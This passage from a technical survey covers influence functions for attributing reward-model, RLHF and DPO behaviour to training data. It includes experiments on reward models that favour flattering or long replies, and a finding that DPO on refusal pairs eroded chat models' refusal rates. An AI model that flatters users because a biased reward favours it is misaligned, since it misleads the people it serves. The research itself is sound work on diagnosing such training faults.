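Changing the source of the validation data lowered the AUC less. HelpSteer2 has more varied prompts, and a newer model wrote its responses. With 145 short winning responses from that dataset, the AUC was 0.620, barely above the 0.616 for confidence. The size of the validation set mattered less, with the AUC levelling off at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy.

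A retraining test swapped the labels of the most suspect pairs in the biased dataset. The clean dataset is the original, without planted errors. The last two columns show accuracy on validation pairs where the preferred response is short and where it is long.

| Training data, length experiment | Short winners | Long winners |
|---|---|---|
| With planted errors | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| After swapping 3.28% of labels | 54.5% | 42.8% |
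| After swapping 6.56% | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| After swapping 9.84% | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Clean dataset | 58.5% | 41.8% |

Min and colleagues suggest that the most swaps gave higher accuracy on short winners than the clean dataset did because the swaps also corrected errors already in the data. But accuracy on long winners fell at every step, which would also happen if the swaps simply taught the model to prefer short responses. Overall accuracy, weighted by the sizes of the two sets, was 47% with the planted errors, 49% after the most swaps and 49% with clean data. None of these models did better than chance overall, so the test provides little evidence about whether the swaps produced a better reward model.

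The sycophancy results look better. Swapping 6.26% of the labels raised accuracy from 55.6% to 71.9% on pairs with a less sycophantic winner and lowered it from 74.0% to 68.0% on pairs with a more sycophantic winner. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, compared with 68% for clean data. These figures come from only 321 validation pairs.

Influence scores might also help labelers improve. Min and colleagues simulated this with HelpSteer2, where an expert labelled 432 pairs and a non-expert labelled 8,218. Both labelers compared responses by a weighted sum of scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but they used different weights. Using the expert's pairs as the validation set, Min and colleagues split the non-expert's labels by influence score into a more harmful and a less harmful half, then fitted new weights that separated the two halves. Agreement with the expert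 rose by 15.8 percentage points from about 73%, while the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points. The simulation assumes that both labelers would give a response the same four scores, which real labelers might not do.

### Removing harmful pairs

Pruning relies on scores for removing pairs rather than swapping their preference labels. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and removed the pairs with the worst scores. They used LLaMA-3.2-1B with about 1.2 million LoRA parameters and left out the source texts, so the model had to judge each summary alone. The measurement was the average loss on 100 validation pairs. They solved for the inverse curvature with conjugate gradients, an iterative method, and set the damping to 0.01.

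Fein and Aranguiz-Dias got the highest accuracy after retraining when they removed the worst 10% of pairs. This was 1.5% above training on the full dataset, but they report that the gain was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 1.5 percentage points. Removing the pairs that gradient similarity ranked worst did about as well as removing random ones.

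Gradient similarity was better than influence at finding helpful pairs. Removing the 30% it ranked most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left accuracy at about 56%. This may be because most of what the model learns lies in a few directions that many pairs support. Gradient similarity would rank those pairs highly, so removing thousands of them would eliminate most of what the model learned. Influence divides by the curvature, which would lower their scores because other pairs can compensate for a small change to any one of them.

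Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate instead that helpful pairs lie in flat regions, where the inverse curvature is close to the identity and both methods work well, while harmful pairs lie on steep slopes. Their own rankings don't fit this explanation. If the inverse were close to the identity for helpful pairs, the two methods should have agreed on the best pairs, but they agreed hardly better than chance on those and strongly on the worst. The strong agreement on the worst pairs also makes it hard to explain why pruning by one method should help and pruning by the other shouldn't, unless much of the difference is noise.

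The curvature calculation may have added to the noise. Conjugate gradients require the matrix to stay fixed between steps, but the algorithm estimated it from a new batch of 20 pairs at every step. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether curvature helps in reward models, and it covers only one small dataset.

### Reweighting every pair

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) changed the weight of every pair, rather than removing pairs, to reduce a reward model's preference for long and heavily formatted responses. They trained Gemma 2 9B on a public preference dataset and evaluated it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents the same content in plainer and more elaborate styles. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the styles match in the Normal split, and the wrong response has the more elaborate style in the Hard split.

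The method uses the Bayesian influence score of Kreer and colleagues, with a correction that keeps the total weight of the training pairs constant. It computes each training pair's influence on the loss on each split, which gives a matrix with one row per split and one column per pair. The goal is to worsen results on Easy and improve them on Hard. The pseudo-inverse of the matrix gives the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should do this to first order. Training then restarts with the new weights.

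| RM-Bench split | Original weights | New weights | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | −14.0 |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | −1.5 |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | +14.2 |

The changes, averaged over five training runs, were in the direction the scores predicted, which is encouraging for an influence-function method. But the gain on Hard almost equaled the loss on Easy, and accuracy on Normal fell slightly. The model relied less on style without becoming better at judging content. The target and the main test came from the same benchmark, and on a different one, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

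Wang and colleagues designed a more detailed target after the simpler one caused a collapse on safety prompts that the model should answer. They traced most of the collapse to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this with an ablation. The new target treated each difficulty split separately for five kinds of prompt, such as code and chat. It raised scores by 10.2 points on Hard and 1.7 overall, but lowered them by 4.3 on RewardBench 2. The weights computed on the 9B model also reduced the bias in the 2B and 27B Gemma models, and partly in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that they reflect something about the data and not just one model's parameters.

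## Reinforcement learning from a reward model

Min and colleagues score preference pairs only by their influence on the reward model, so the scores don't show how a labeler's choice changed the language model's replies.

A preference pair changes the reward model's parameters and therefore the rewards of possible replies. Those rewards then shape the trained language model, or policy. The influence formula for preference pairs gives the effect on the rewards, but not on the policy. When the measurement is the reward of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, the formula gives $\dot r(x,y)$, the derivative of that reward with respect to the pair's weight $\epsilon$.

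### From rewards to the ideal policy

As in the derivation of DPO, the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ is $p^*(y\mid x)=p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms,

$$\log p^*(y\mid x)=\log p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x).$$

The reference model doesn't depend on the pair, so its term drops out when we differentiate. The last term gives an average over the policy's own replies:

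$$\frac{d\log Z(x)}{d\epsilon}=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\sum_{y'}p_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\,\frac{\dot r(x,y')}{\beta}=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p^*}\big[\dot r(x,y')\big].$$

The log-probability of a reply therefore changes by its reward change, less the average reward change, divided by $\beta$:

$$\frac{d\log p^*(y\mid x)}{d\epsilon}=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\dot r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p^*}\big[\dot r(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

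A small change in reward can have a large effect on a reply's probability. For example, if $\beta=0.1$ and a reply's reward rises by 0.02 more than the average, its log-probability rises by 0.2, which makes the reply 22% more likely.

Suppose the policy answers a weak poem in one of three ways, and extra weight on one preference pair changes their rewards as follows.

| Reply | Old probability | Reward change | Predicted change in log-probability | New probability |
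|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.20 | +0.03 | +0.19 | 0.240 |
| Mixed | 0.50 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.492 |
| Critical | 0.30 | 0 | −0.11 | 0.267 |

The average reward change is 0.011, so the mixed reply becomes slightly less likely even though its reward rose. If all three rewards had risen equally, the replies' probabilities would not have changed. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any reward shift that depends only on the prompt.

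Combining this formula with the behaviour-rate gradient gives the effect on how often the policy flatters, $\text{Cov}_{y\sim p^*}(b(y),\dot r(x,y))/\beta$. In the example, the effect is 0.038, so the predicted rate rises from 20% to 23.8%, compared with an exact new rate of 24.0%. The calculation requires samples from the policy and gradients of the reward model, but no gradients of the policy.

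*Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2024) derives a more general version of the formula above for tasks with many successive actions, where a change in reward also affects the value of later states. With a single action, it reduces to that formula, apart from the reference model. The paper uses it to adjust reward functions and doesn't attribute behaviour to individual labels.

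### Why real training ends up elsewhere

The formula assumes a policy that can set the probability of every reply separately. In a neural network, replies share parameters, so making one reply more likely also changes the probabilities of others. The formula also assumes that training reaches the optimum, but a short run may end far from it.

The difference matters most for rare behaviour. If a policy has a separate logit for each reply, then after one small training step of size $\eta$ from the reference model, the pair's effect on a logit is $\eta\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ times the relative reward change. At the optimum, the relative reward change is multiplied by $1/\beta$ for every reply. So for the same relative reward change, the logit of a reply with probability 0.2 moves 200 times as far early in training as that of a reply with probability 0.001, although the formula for the optimum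 predicts equal changes in log-probability. The formula could therefore greatly overstate a pair's effect on behaviour that was rare in the reference model.

The reward model also affects how fast training approaches the optimum. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that learning is slow when a policy's usual replies get nearly equal rewards. The minimum time to raise the expected reward by a given amount scales as the variance of those rewards to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum ten times as long. They also prove, for policies with a separate logit per reply, that training can be slower with a reward model that ranks every pair of replies correctly than with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a substitute reward model sometimes worked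 better than the true reward because its rewards varied more across replies.

A preference pair can therefore affect the policy without changing the reward model's accuracy, if it widens or narrows the reward gaps between likely replies. The effect also depends on which language model is trained with the reward model. Razin and colleagues show that the same reward model can produce high reward variance for one policy and low variance for another, so a pair's influence on the reward model is not enough to determine its influence on each policy trained with it.

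### When the model writes its own training data

We can ask which prompts or replies during reinforcement learning caused a behaviour, instead of tracing it back to preference labels. This is difficult because, as noted at the outset, the policy generates its own training data. It generates a new batch of replies for each round of gradient steps, so removing one reply changes every later batch.

Holding later replies fixed can mislead, as a small example shows. The policy's only parameter is the log-odds of flattering, it flatters with probability $p=0.1$, and each flattering reply earns a reward of 1. Plain policy gradient with a learning rate of 1 raises the log-odds by the share of flattering replies in the batch times $1-p$, or $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. Suppose that deleting an earlier reply lowers the log-odds by a tiny amount $\delta$.

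- If the next batch stays the same, the weaker policy gets a slightly bigger push, and the gap shrinks to $0.991\,\delta$.
- If the policy writes a new batch, it flatters less often and earns less reward for flattery, so the gap grows to $1.072\,\delta$ on average.

An influence formula for a fixed dataset gives the first answer. It is reliable for about one round of updates, while the batch is fixed, but its error can compound after that.

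### Scoring one round at a time

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by attributing each round's update only to that round's data. They study proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO estimates an advantage $\hat A$ for each action, which is how much better the outcome was than a second network, the critic, expected. It then maximises

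$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-c,1+c)\,\hat A\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch, and clipping removes the incentive to move $\rho$ more than $c$ away from 1. At the start of a round, $\rho=1$, so the gradient is $\hat A\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$.

The score is TracIn's dot product, restricted to the steps within the round. To explain a particular action, Hu and colleagues measure its log-probability. To find which records helped the policy earn reward, they measure the average of $\hat A\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the batch. At the start of the round, the gradient of this average is the mean of the records' gradients used in the policy update, so a record scores high if its gradient aligns with that mean.

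This is convenient because the method needs no separate validation data, but it can't detect a mistake that most of the batch shares. If the reward model consistently rewards flattery too much, flattering replies will match the batch average and get high influence scores. Hu and colleagues also found that the scores were less reliable in rounds where ordinary PPO made performance worse.

They first tested the method on six simulated tasks, such as crossing a grid, driving on a highway and walking on two legs. On the grid, the records with the worst scores tended to have wrong advantage estimates, which rewarded bad moves or penalised good ones. In the driving task, they traced how a car learned to slow down behind another. At first, the top records were simply those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one. Later, they came mostly from similar traffic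 situations. Near convergence, the scores were mostly noise.

Hu and colleagues then used the scores to filter each batch before training on it. Filtered runs needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO's best performance, while random filtering did worse than no filtering. Removing every record with a negative score was often too much, and the best share of them to remove ranged from half in simple tasks to a sixteenth in the walking task. The headline results use the best share for each task, so they are somewhat optimistic.

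For language models, the unit is a whole reply. Hu and colleagues trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo to write less toxic text. In each round, the model wrote 30-token continuations of 256 prompts, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. Filtering removed about half of the replies and cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds, including about 2 seconds for scoring. The filtered run matched ordinary PPO's reward in about a third as many rounds and converged to a higher reward in a quarter of the total time. It also reduced toxicity on different prompts, as judged by a different classifier.

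The result again depended on the choice of measurement. The successful version used the log-probability of the whole reply, weighted by the advantage at its last token, which is the token that receives the classifier's grade. The measurement from the control tasks helped at first, but performance soon levelled off at that of ordinary PPO.

These results show that the scores can be used to find replies worth skipping, but not what the final model would have been like without a given reply. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning.

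### Following a reply into later rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, do define a counterfactual. They ask how the final policy would change if one use of one record disappeared and training continued from there, including the collection of new data. Their estimate follows the resulting shift $\Delta$ in the parameters through each later step:

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=(I-\eta H)\,\Delta+B\,\Delta_{\text{start}}.$$

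The first term is the one from unrolled differentiation, where $H$ is the curvature of the current batch. The second term accounts for the new data, and $\Delta_{\text{start}}$ is the shift in the policy that collected the batch. Because a single sampled reply has no derivative, $B$ estimates the derivative of the expected update, using the same identity as the behaviour-rate gradient.

A record's score can reverse when its effect is measured over more rounds of training. In a simulated moon landing, some records that steadied the craft looked harmful over one round but helped over several. Liu and colleagues also compared their estimates with the results of retraining over two consecutive rounds on two simulated robots, collecting new data in the second round.

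| Method | LDS, Ant | LDS, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF with the sampling term | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Tracking later optimisation steps clearly helped, but accounting for new data made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues support this with a proof that the sampling term stays relatively small if the learning rate falls in proportion to the number of rounds since the record. However, the test covered only two rounds. In the flattery example, the two calculations also differ by only 8% after one new batch, and the difference matters mainly if it compounds. Liu and colleagues do not determine when sampling effects become dominant.

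Their filtering method leaves out the sampling term. It trains for up to five rounds, scores all the data from them, then repeats the training without the worst records. On the GPT-Neo toxicity task, it reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as one-round filtering.

Scoring a prompt instead of a reply requires averaging over the replies that the current policy would write, and generating those replies is slow. In one setup with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, generating a batch took 320 seconds, while a gradient step took 36. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore reuses replies that the initial model wrote before training and weights them by how likely the current policy is to produce them. Its experiments use mathematics problems, where a program checks the answer, so no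 reward model is needed. Training on the highest-scoring 10% of prompts, reselected at each stage, took 2.66 times fewer steps than training on all prompts.

Reusing old replies works only while the policy stays close to the initial model. If flattery emerged during reinforcement learning, the old replies would contain few examples of it, and reweighting them could not make up for the missing ones.

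### I-PPO and a human standard

One-round filtering judges each reply against the rest of the batch. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, instead compare it with solutions that people prefer. Their method, influence-guided PPO (I-PPO), scores a reply $z$ by the dot product of two gradients:

$$S(z)=\nabla L_{\text{PPO}}(z)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal V).$$

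The second gradient comes from the next-token loss on a validation set $\mathcal V$ of questions with worked solutions. A positive score means a small training step on the reply would make those solutions more likely. I-PPO discards replies with negative scores and weights each remaining reply by its score divided by the average score of the remaining replies. Training stops when no reply in a batch has a positive score.

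Shu and colleagues chose PPO over GRPO because GRPO scores each reply relative to others for the same prompt. Removing one reply therefore changes the advantages of the others, and a gradient computed for that reply alone does not capture this change. For example, if one of four replies is correct, the rewards might be 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the correct reply gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Without the correct reply, the remaining rewards are all equal and the group provides no learning signal.

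They tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning, with rewards based only on the final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct sampled answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | SFT only | GRPO | PPO | I-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B | 39.3 | 39.7 | 40.3 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.0 | 61.3 | 62.0 | 68.4 |
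| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.6 | 61.1 | 59.1 | 69.9 |
| Phi-3-4B | 65.4 | 68.9 | 67.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.0 | 51.1 | 55.7 | 68.3 |

I-PPO's advantage was statistically significant in 36 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and metric. On GSM8K, its gains over PPO were smaller, between 1.7 and 4.2 points, when the models answered by majority vote over eight samples. I-PPO seems to have improved the models' consistency more than their ability to solve new problems. Random filtering and equal weighting of the remaining replies both did worse than the full method, so the scores carried useful information.

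Scoring replies with the validation gradient assumes that making human-preferred solutions more likely also makes the model reason better. But the next-token loss covers their wording and layout as well as their logic, so a sound solution in a different style may get a negative score. Shu and colleagues report that I-PPO filters out flawed reasoning. Among mathematics replies with correct answers, GPT-4o flagged skipped steps in 23% to 30% of those with negative scores and 11% to 19% of those with positive scores, depending on the model. One flagged reply calculates that a train going 20% farther than 200 miles covers $1.2\times200=240$ miles, which is correct and easy to follow. Some of the difference may therefore reflect a preference for solutions written out at length.

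The sign of the advantage also causes I-PPO to discard wrong answers that look convincing, so the model isn't corrected for them. Near the start of a round, the score is roughly the reply's advantage times the similarity between its gradient and that of the human solutions. A wrong answer that resembles a human solution has a negative advantage and a positive similarity, so its score is negative and I-PPO discards it.

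I-PPO also had access to the validation solutions during reinforcement learning, while PPO and GRPO did not. The ablations varied the size of the validation set and replaced the scores with those from a separate model that grades reasoning steps, but none added ordinary supervised training on the same solutions. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing the right replies and how much from the extra human examples.

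## Direct preference optimization

Because DPO trains the language model directly on fixed preference pairs, a single influence formula can estimate how a pair affects the finished model. Using the formula still requires choosing what to measure, and the obvious choice, the margin, can be misleading.

### The influence of one pair on another

DPO's margin is

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right].$$

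The reference model's probabilities don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient. If $g_+$ and $g_-$ are the gradients of $\log p_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)$ and $\log p_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)$, then $\nabla m=\beta(g_+-g_-)$, and the pairwise formula becomes

$$\mathcal I_f(z)=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}(g_+-g_-).$$

Suppose the measurement is the margin of a query pair, whose gradients carry a prime. Without curvature, the score is $\beta^2\sigma(-m)$ times

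$$(g'_+-g'_-)\cdot(g_+-g_-)=g'_+\cdot g_+\;+\;g'_-\cdot g_-\;-\;g'_+\cdot g_-\;-\;g'_-\cdot g_+.$$

Very different pairs can get the same total.

| Resemblance between the pairs | $g'_+\cdot g_+$ | $g'_-\cdot g_-$ | $g'_+\cdot g_-$ | $g'_-\cdot g_+$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar chosen responses | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Similar rejected responses | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All four responses alike | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
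| Training choice resembles the query's rejected response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Suppose the query pair prefers a flattering reply about a poem to a frank critique. A training pair can score high because its chosen response gushes about another poem. It can score just as high because its rejected response is a blunt critique, even if its chosen response is a soup recipe. Someone who reads only the chosen responses of the top-ranked pairs would miss this second cause, so reporting the four terms separately helps. Each term is the gradient similarity that SFT would give for two single responses. Including the curvature puts $H^{-1}$ inside each product but keeps the same four terms.

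Tokens before the two responses diverge cancel from the margin and its gradient, as they do in a measurement that compares two responses. The margin sums over the remaining tokens in each response without dividing by length. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one 50, and training on other data raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin rises by $0.1\times0.02\times150=0.3$, although the model has learned nothing about which response is better. Length also affects the four terms. If the query pair has the same lengths, $g'_+\cdot g_+$ sums over 40,000 pairs of tokens and $g'_-\cdot g_-$ over only 2,500, so the longer responses will often dominate the score.

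### What β and the reference model do

The constant $\beta$ determines how far the model must move before a pair's weight, $\sigma(-m)$, becomes small. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 2 means that the two log-ratios differ by 20, so training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The pair still has a weight of 0.12. With $\beta=0.01$, the same change in odds would give a margin of 0.2 and a weight of 0.45. *LSC-DPO* (2026) treats this weight as a signal of how much the loss still responds to the pair, and proposes an update rule that regulates the weight during training.

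The reference model affects the weight of the gradient but not its direction. Because the margin is measured relative to the reference, it can be positive even when the model assigns a higher probability to the rejected response. Suppose the reference gives the rejected response a log-probability 10 higher than that of the chosen response, and training reduces the gap to 5. With $\beta=0.1$ the margin is 0.5, so the pair is correctly ranked under DPO, but the model is still about 150 times as likely to generate the rejected response as the chosen one.

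Some versions of DPO also change the reference during training. Gorbatovski and colleagues either blend the current model into the reference or replace the reference with the current model at intervals. For a Llama 3 base model with 8 billion parameters, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, from 18% to about 27%. Influence scores from such a run are harder to interpret. Each replacement returns every margin to zero. The weight of a pair with a margin of 4 then rises from 0.018 to 0.5, which changes its influence score even though the model's parameters are the same.

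### Why a wider margin can mislead

A margin can widen because the chosen response becomes more likely or because the rejected one becomes less likely. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 2 and that of the rejected one falls by 12, the margin rises by 1 with $\beta=0.1$, even though the chosen response is only 14% as likely as before.

A small training step on a pair moves the parameters in the direction $g_+-g_-$. To first order, and up to a positive constant, the step has the following effects.

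| Quantity | Change | With $g_+=(1,0)$ and $g_-=(2,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | $\lVert g_+\rVert^2-g_+\cdot g_-$ | −1 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | $g_+\cdot g_--\lVert g_-\rVert^2$ | −3 |
| Difference between them | $\lVert g_+-g_-\rVert^2$ | +2 |

Training on a pair can't shrink the margin between its two responses, so every pair looks helpful when we measure its effect on its own margin. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever $g_+\cdot g_-$ exceeds $\lVert g_+\rVert^2$. This happens when the two responses' gradients point in similar directions and the chosen response's gradient is smaller, perhaps because an earlier SFT stage already trained the model on that response.

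*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement and showed that it occurs even when models are trained with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest fall in the probability of the chosen token during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
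|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

In the first row, the displacement is harmless because the output still means yes. In the other two, where the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues explain this using the output layer's vector for each token. Training pushes along the difference between the vectors for the chosen and rejected tokens. If those vectors are alike, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the meaning of the chosen token.

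For longer responses, they derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $s_+$ be the sum of the model's final hidden vectors over the positions of the chosen response, and $s_-$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES}=s_+\cdot s_--\lVert s_+\rVert^2.$$

This has the same form as the change in the chosen response's log-probability, with the sign reversed. The resemblance arises because, in the output layer, the dot product of two token gradients equals the dot product of their hidden vectors times a coefficient that depends on the predicted probabilities. Razin and colleagues found these coefficients to be mostly positive and set them all to 1. CHES is therefore close to a gradient similarity score for a pair's effect on its own chosen response, but computing it requires no gradients.

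Training on sets of 512 preference pairs lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses more when the pairs had higher CHES scores, and raised it when the scores were low. Two simpler measures of similarity, the edit distance between the responses and the dot product of their last hidden vectors, didn't predict the decline.

Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses that each model had generated. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the decline and raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did.

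We should therefore compute separate influence scores for the query's chosen and rejected responses. The margin's score is their difference multiplied by $\beta$, so this requires only one extra query gradient. A pair of refusals may then have a positive score for the margin but a negative score for the wanted refusal. The separate scores can't distinguish harmful displacement from harmless displacement, such as when "Yes" loses probability to another form of the same word. To find out whether the model refuses less often, we need to measure the refusal rate.

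### Negative curvature

Unlike a reward model's output, DPO's log-probabilities are not linear in the output layer's weights, so even that layer can have negative curvature. Let $H(y)$ be the Hessian of $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, the SFT loss on a response. For one pair, the DPO Hessian is

$$\nabla^2L=\beta^2\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)(g_+-g_-)(g_+-g_-)^{\top}+\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big[H(y^{+})-H(y^{-})\big].$$

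The Gauss–Newton approximation on the margin keeps only the first part of the Hessian. The rest adds the curvature of the chosen response, $H(y^{+})$, and subtracts that of the rejected one, $H(y^{-})$. Both matrices are positive semidefinite in the output layer, so subtracting $H(y^{-})$ tends to introduce negative eigenvalues into the pair's Hessian.

A small $\beta$ makes the missing second part relatively more important. With $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 0, the first part has a weight of 0.0025 and the second has a weight of 0.05. The sizes of the parts also depend on the responses, since the first part contains the square of a gradient summed over many tokens.

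*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) estimated the extreme eigenvalues in the output layer after three kinds of preference training, including SimPO and GAPO. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token and no reference model. GAPO, which the paper introduces, gives less weight to pairs whose margins collapse when a small parameter change lowers the average margin of the batch.

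| Training method | Largest eigenvalue | Most negative eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 149.6 | −143.1 |
| SimPO | 158.8 | −106.9 |
| GAPO | 145.1 | −81.4 |

Cho and colleagues found that after DPO, the most negative curvature was almost as large in magnitude as the most positive. But they measured only one layer, and they averaged eigenvalues over batches. This averaging exaggerates both extremes compared with the Hessian of the whole dataset, where positive and negative curvature from different batches can cancel. The result shows that negative curvature can be substantial under DPO, but not how much it would distort an influence score.

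Negative curvature also makes an early example's effect grow during later training. Later steps shrink a change to the parameters along a direction with positive curvature, but with a curvature of −0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, the change grows to 165% of its original size after 100 steps. A damped Gauss–Newton matrix can't represent this growth.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar process behind the "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of a rejected response also lowers the probability of other responses. Ordinary gradient descent reduces prediction errors along high-curvature directions, but a step that makes a response less likely increases them. The paper counters this by evaluating the gradient at slightly perturbed output-layer weights, which adds little computation.

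### Which pairs to train on

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that training on pairs with mid-ranked influence scores worked better than training on the pairs with the highest scores, which should be the most helpful. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, with SFT and then with five epochs of DPO on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 graded the responses. After each epoch, they scored each training pair by how similar its gradient was to the gradient of the average loss on 3,000 validation pairs, so that a positive score means training on the pair should lower this loss. They then split the training pairs into thirds by score, continued training from the same checkpoint on each third, and tested the resulting models on 300 other pairs.

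| Third of the training pairs | Test loss | Average test margin |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | Rises | Falls below zero |
| Middle scores | Falls steadily | Rises |
| Highest scores | Falls, then rises | Keeps rising |

The average margin and the average loss can both rise, as in the last row, even though a wider margin always means a lower loss for a single pair. For example, if two test pairs both have a margin of 1, the average loss is 0.31. If the margins change to 6 and −1, the average margin rises to 2.5, but the average loss also rises, to 0.66. Training on the highest-scoring pairs apparently widened a few margins a lot and narrowed many others.

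Zhang and colleagues conclude that very high scores reflect overfitting to the validation set, whose labels contain subjective and mistaken choices. Their truncated influence function therefore keeps a pair only if its score lies between a lower and an upper cut-off.

The experiment supports avoiding pairs with extreme scores, but the reason this helps is less certain. Pairs with large gradients tend to get very high or very low scores, while pairs the model has already learned score near zero and fall in the middle. The middle third may have done better partly because its updates were smaller. Comparing groups matched by gradient size would help show how much this contributed.

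The study also replaces the inverse curvature with the identity matrix, so the overfitting from training on the highest-scoring pairs could come from the validation labels, this simplification or both. The full formula would lower the scores of pairs whose gradients point in directions many other pairs share, and might remove some of them from the top third.

### Replacing gradients with two losses

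Even without curvature, scoring the 5,000 pairs for Llama-3.2-1B took almost 10 hours on one H100 GPU, including about 4 hours for the validation gradients. Min and colleagues' compressed LoRA gradients took far less time per pair. Computing gradients for only a few layers to save time would be risky, because Zhang and colleagues found that high scores could be concentrated in some layers or spread over all of them.

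Their substitute, LossDiff-IRM, takes 5 minutes for the same 5,000 pairs and combines two quantities:

- The loss difference (LossDiff) is a pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a copy trained further on the validation set. If that further training were one small gradient step, the difference would be proportional to the gradient similarity score. Berdoz and colleagues work backwards from the query in much the same way.
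- The implicit reward margin (IRM) is the pair's own DPO margin $m$ under the current model.

A pair stays in the training set if both quantities fall in the middle of their ranges.

The correlation with the gradient scores reached 0.77 for the loss difference on Qwen3-0.6B-Base and 0.67 for the margin on the Llama model, but the latter fell to 0.06 by the fifth epoch. One likely reason is the factor $\sigma(-m)$. Early on, a large margin shows that a pair agrees with what the model is learning from the other pairs, but later it also means that this factor gives the pair little weight.

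Zhang and colleagues also report that, on the Llama model, the pairs kept by LossDiff-IRM and those kept by the truncated scores had an overlap of 0.77 after one epoch and 0.67 after five. Large selections overlap partly by chance, so these figures overstate the agreement. After five epochs, selecting by margin alone gave an overlap of 0.55, although the margin had almost no correlation with influence.

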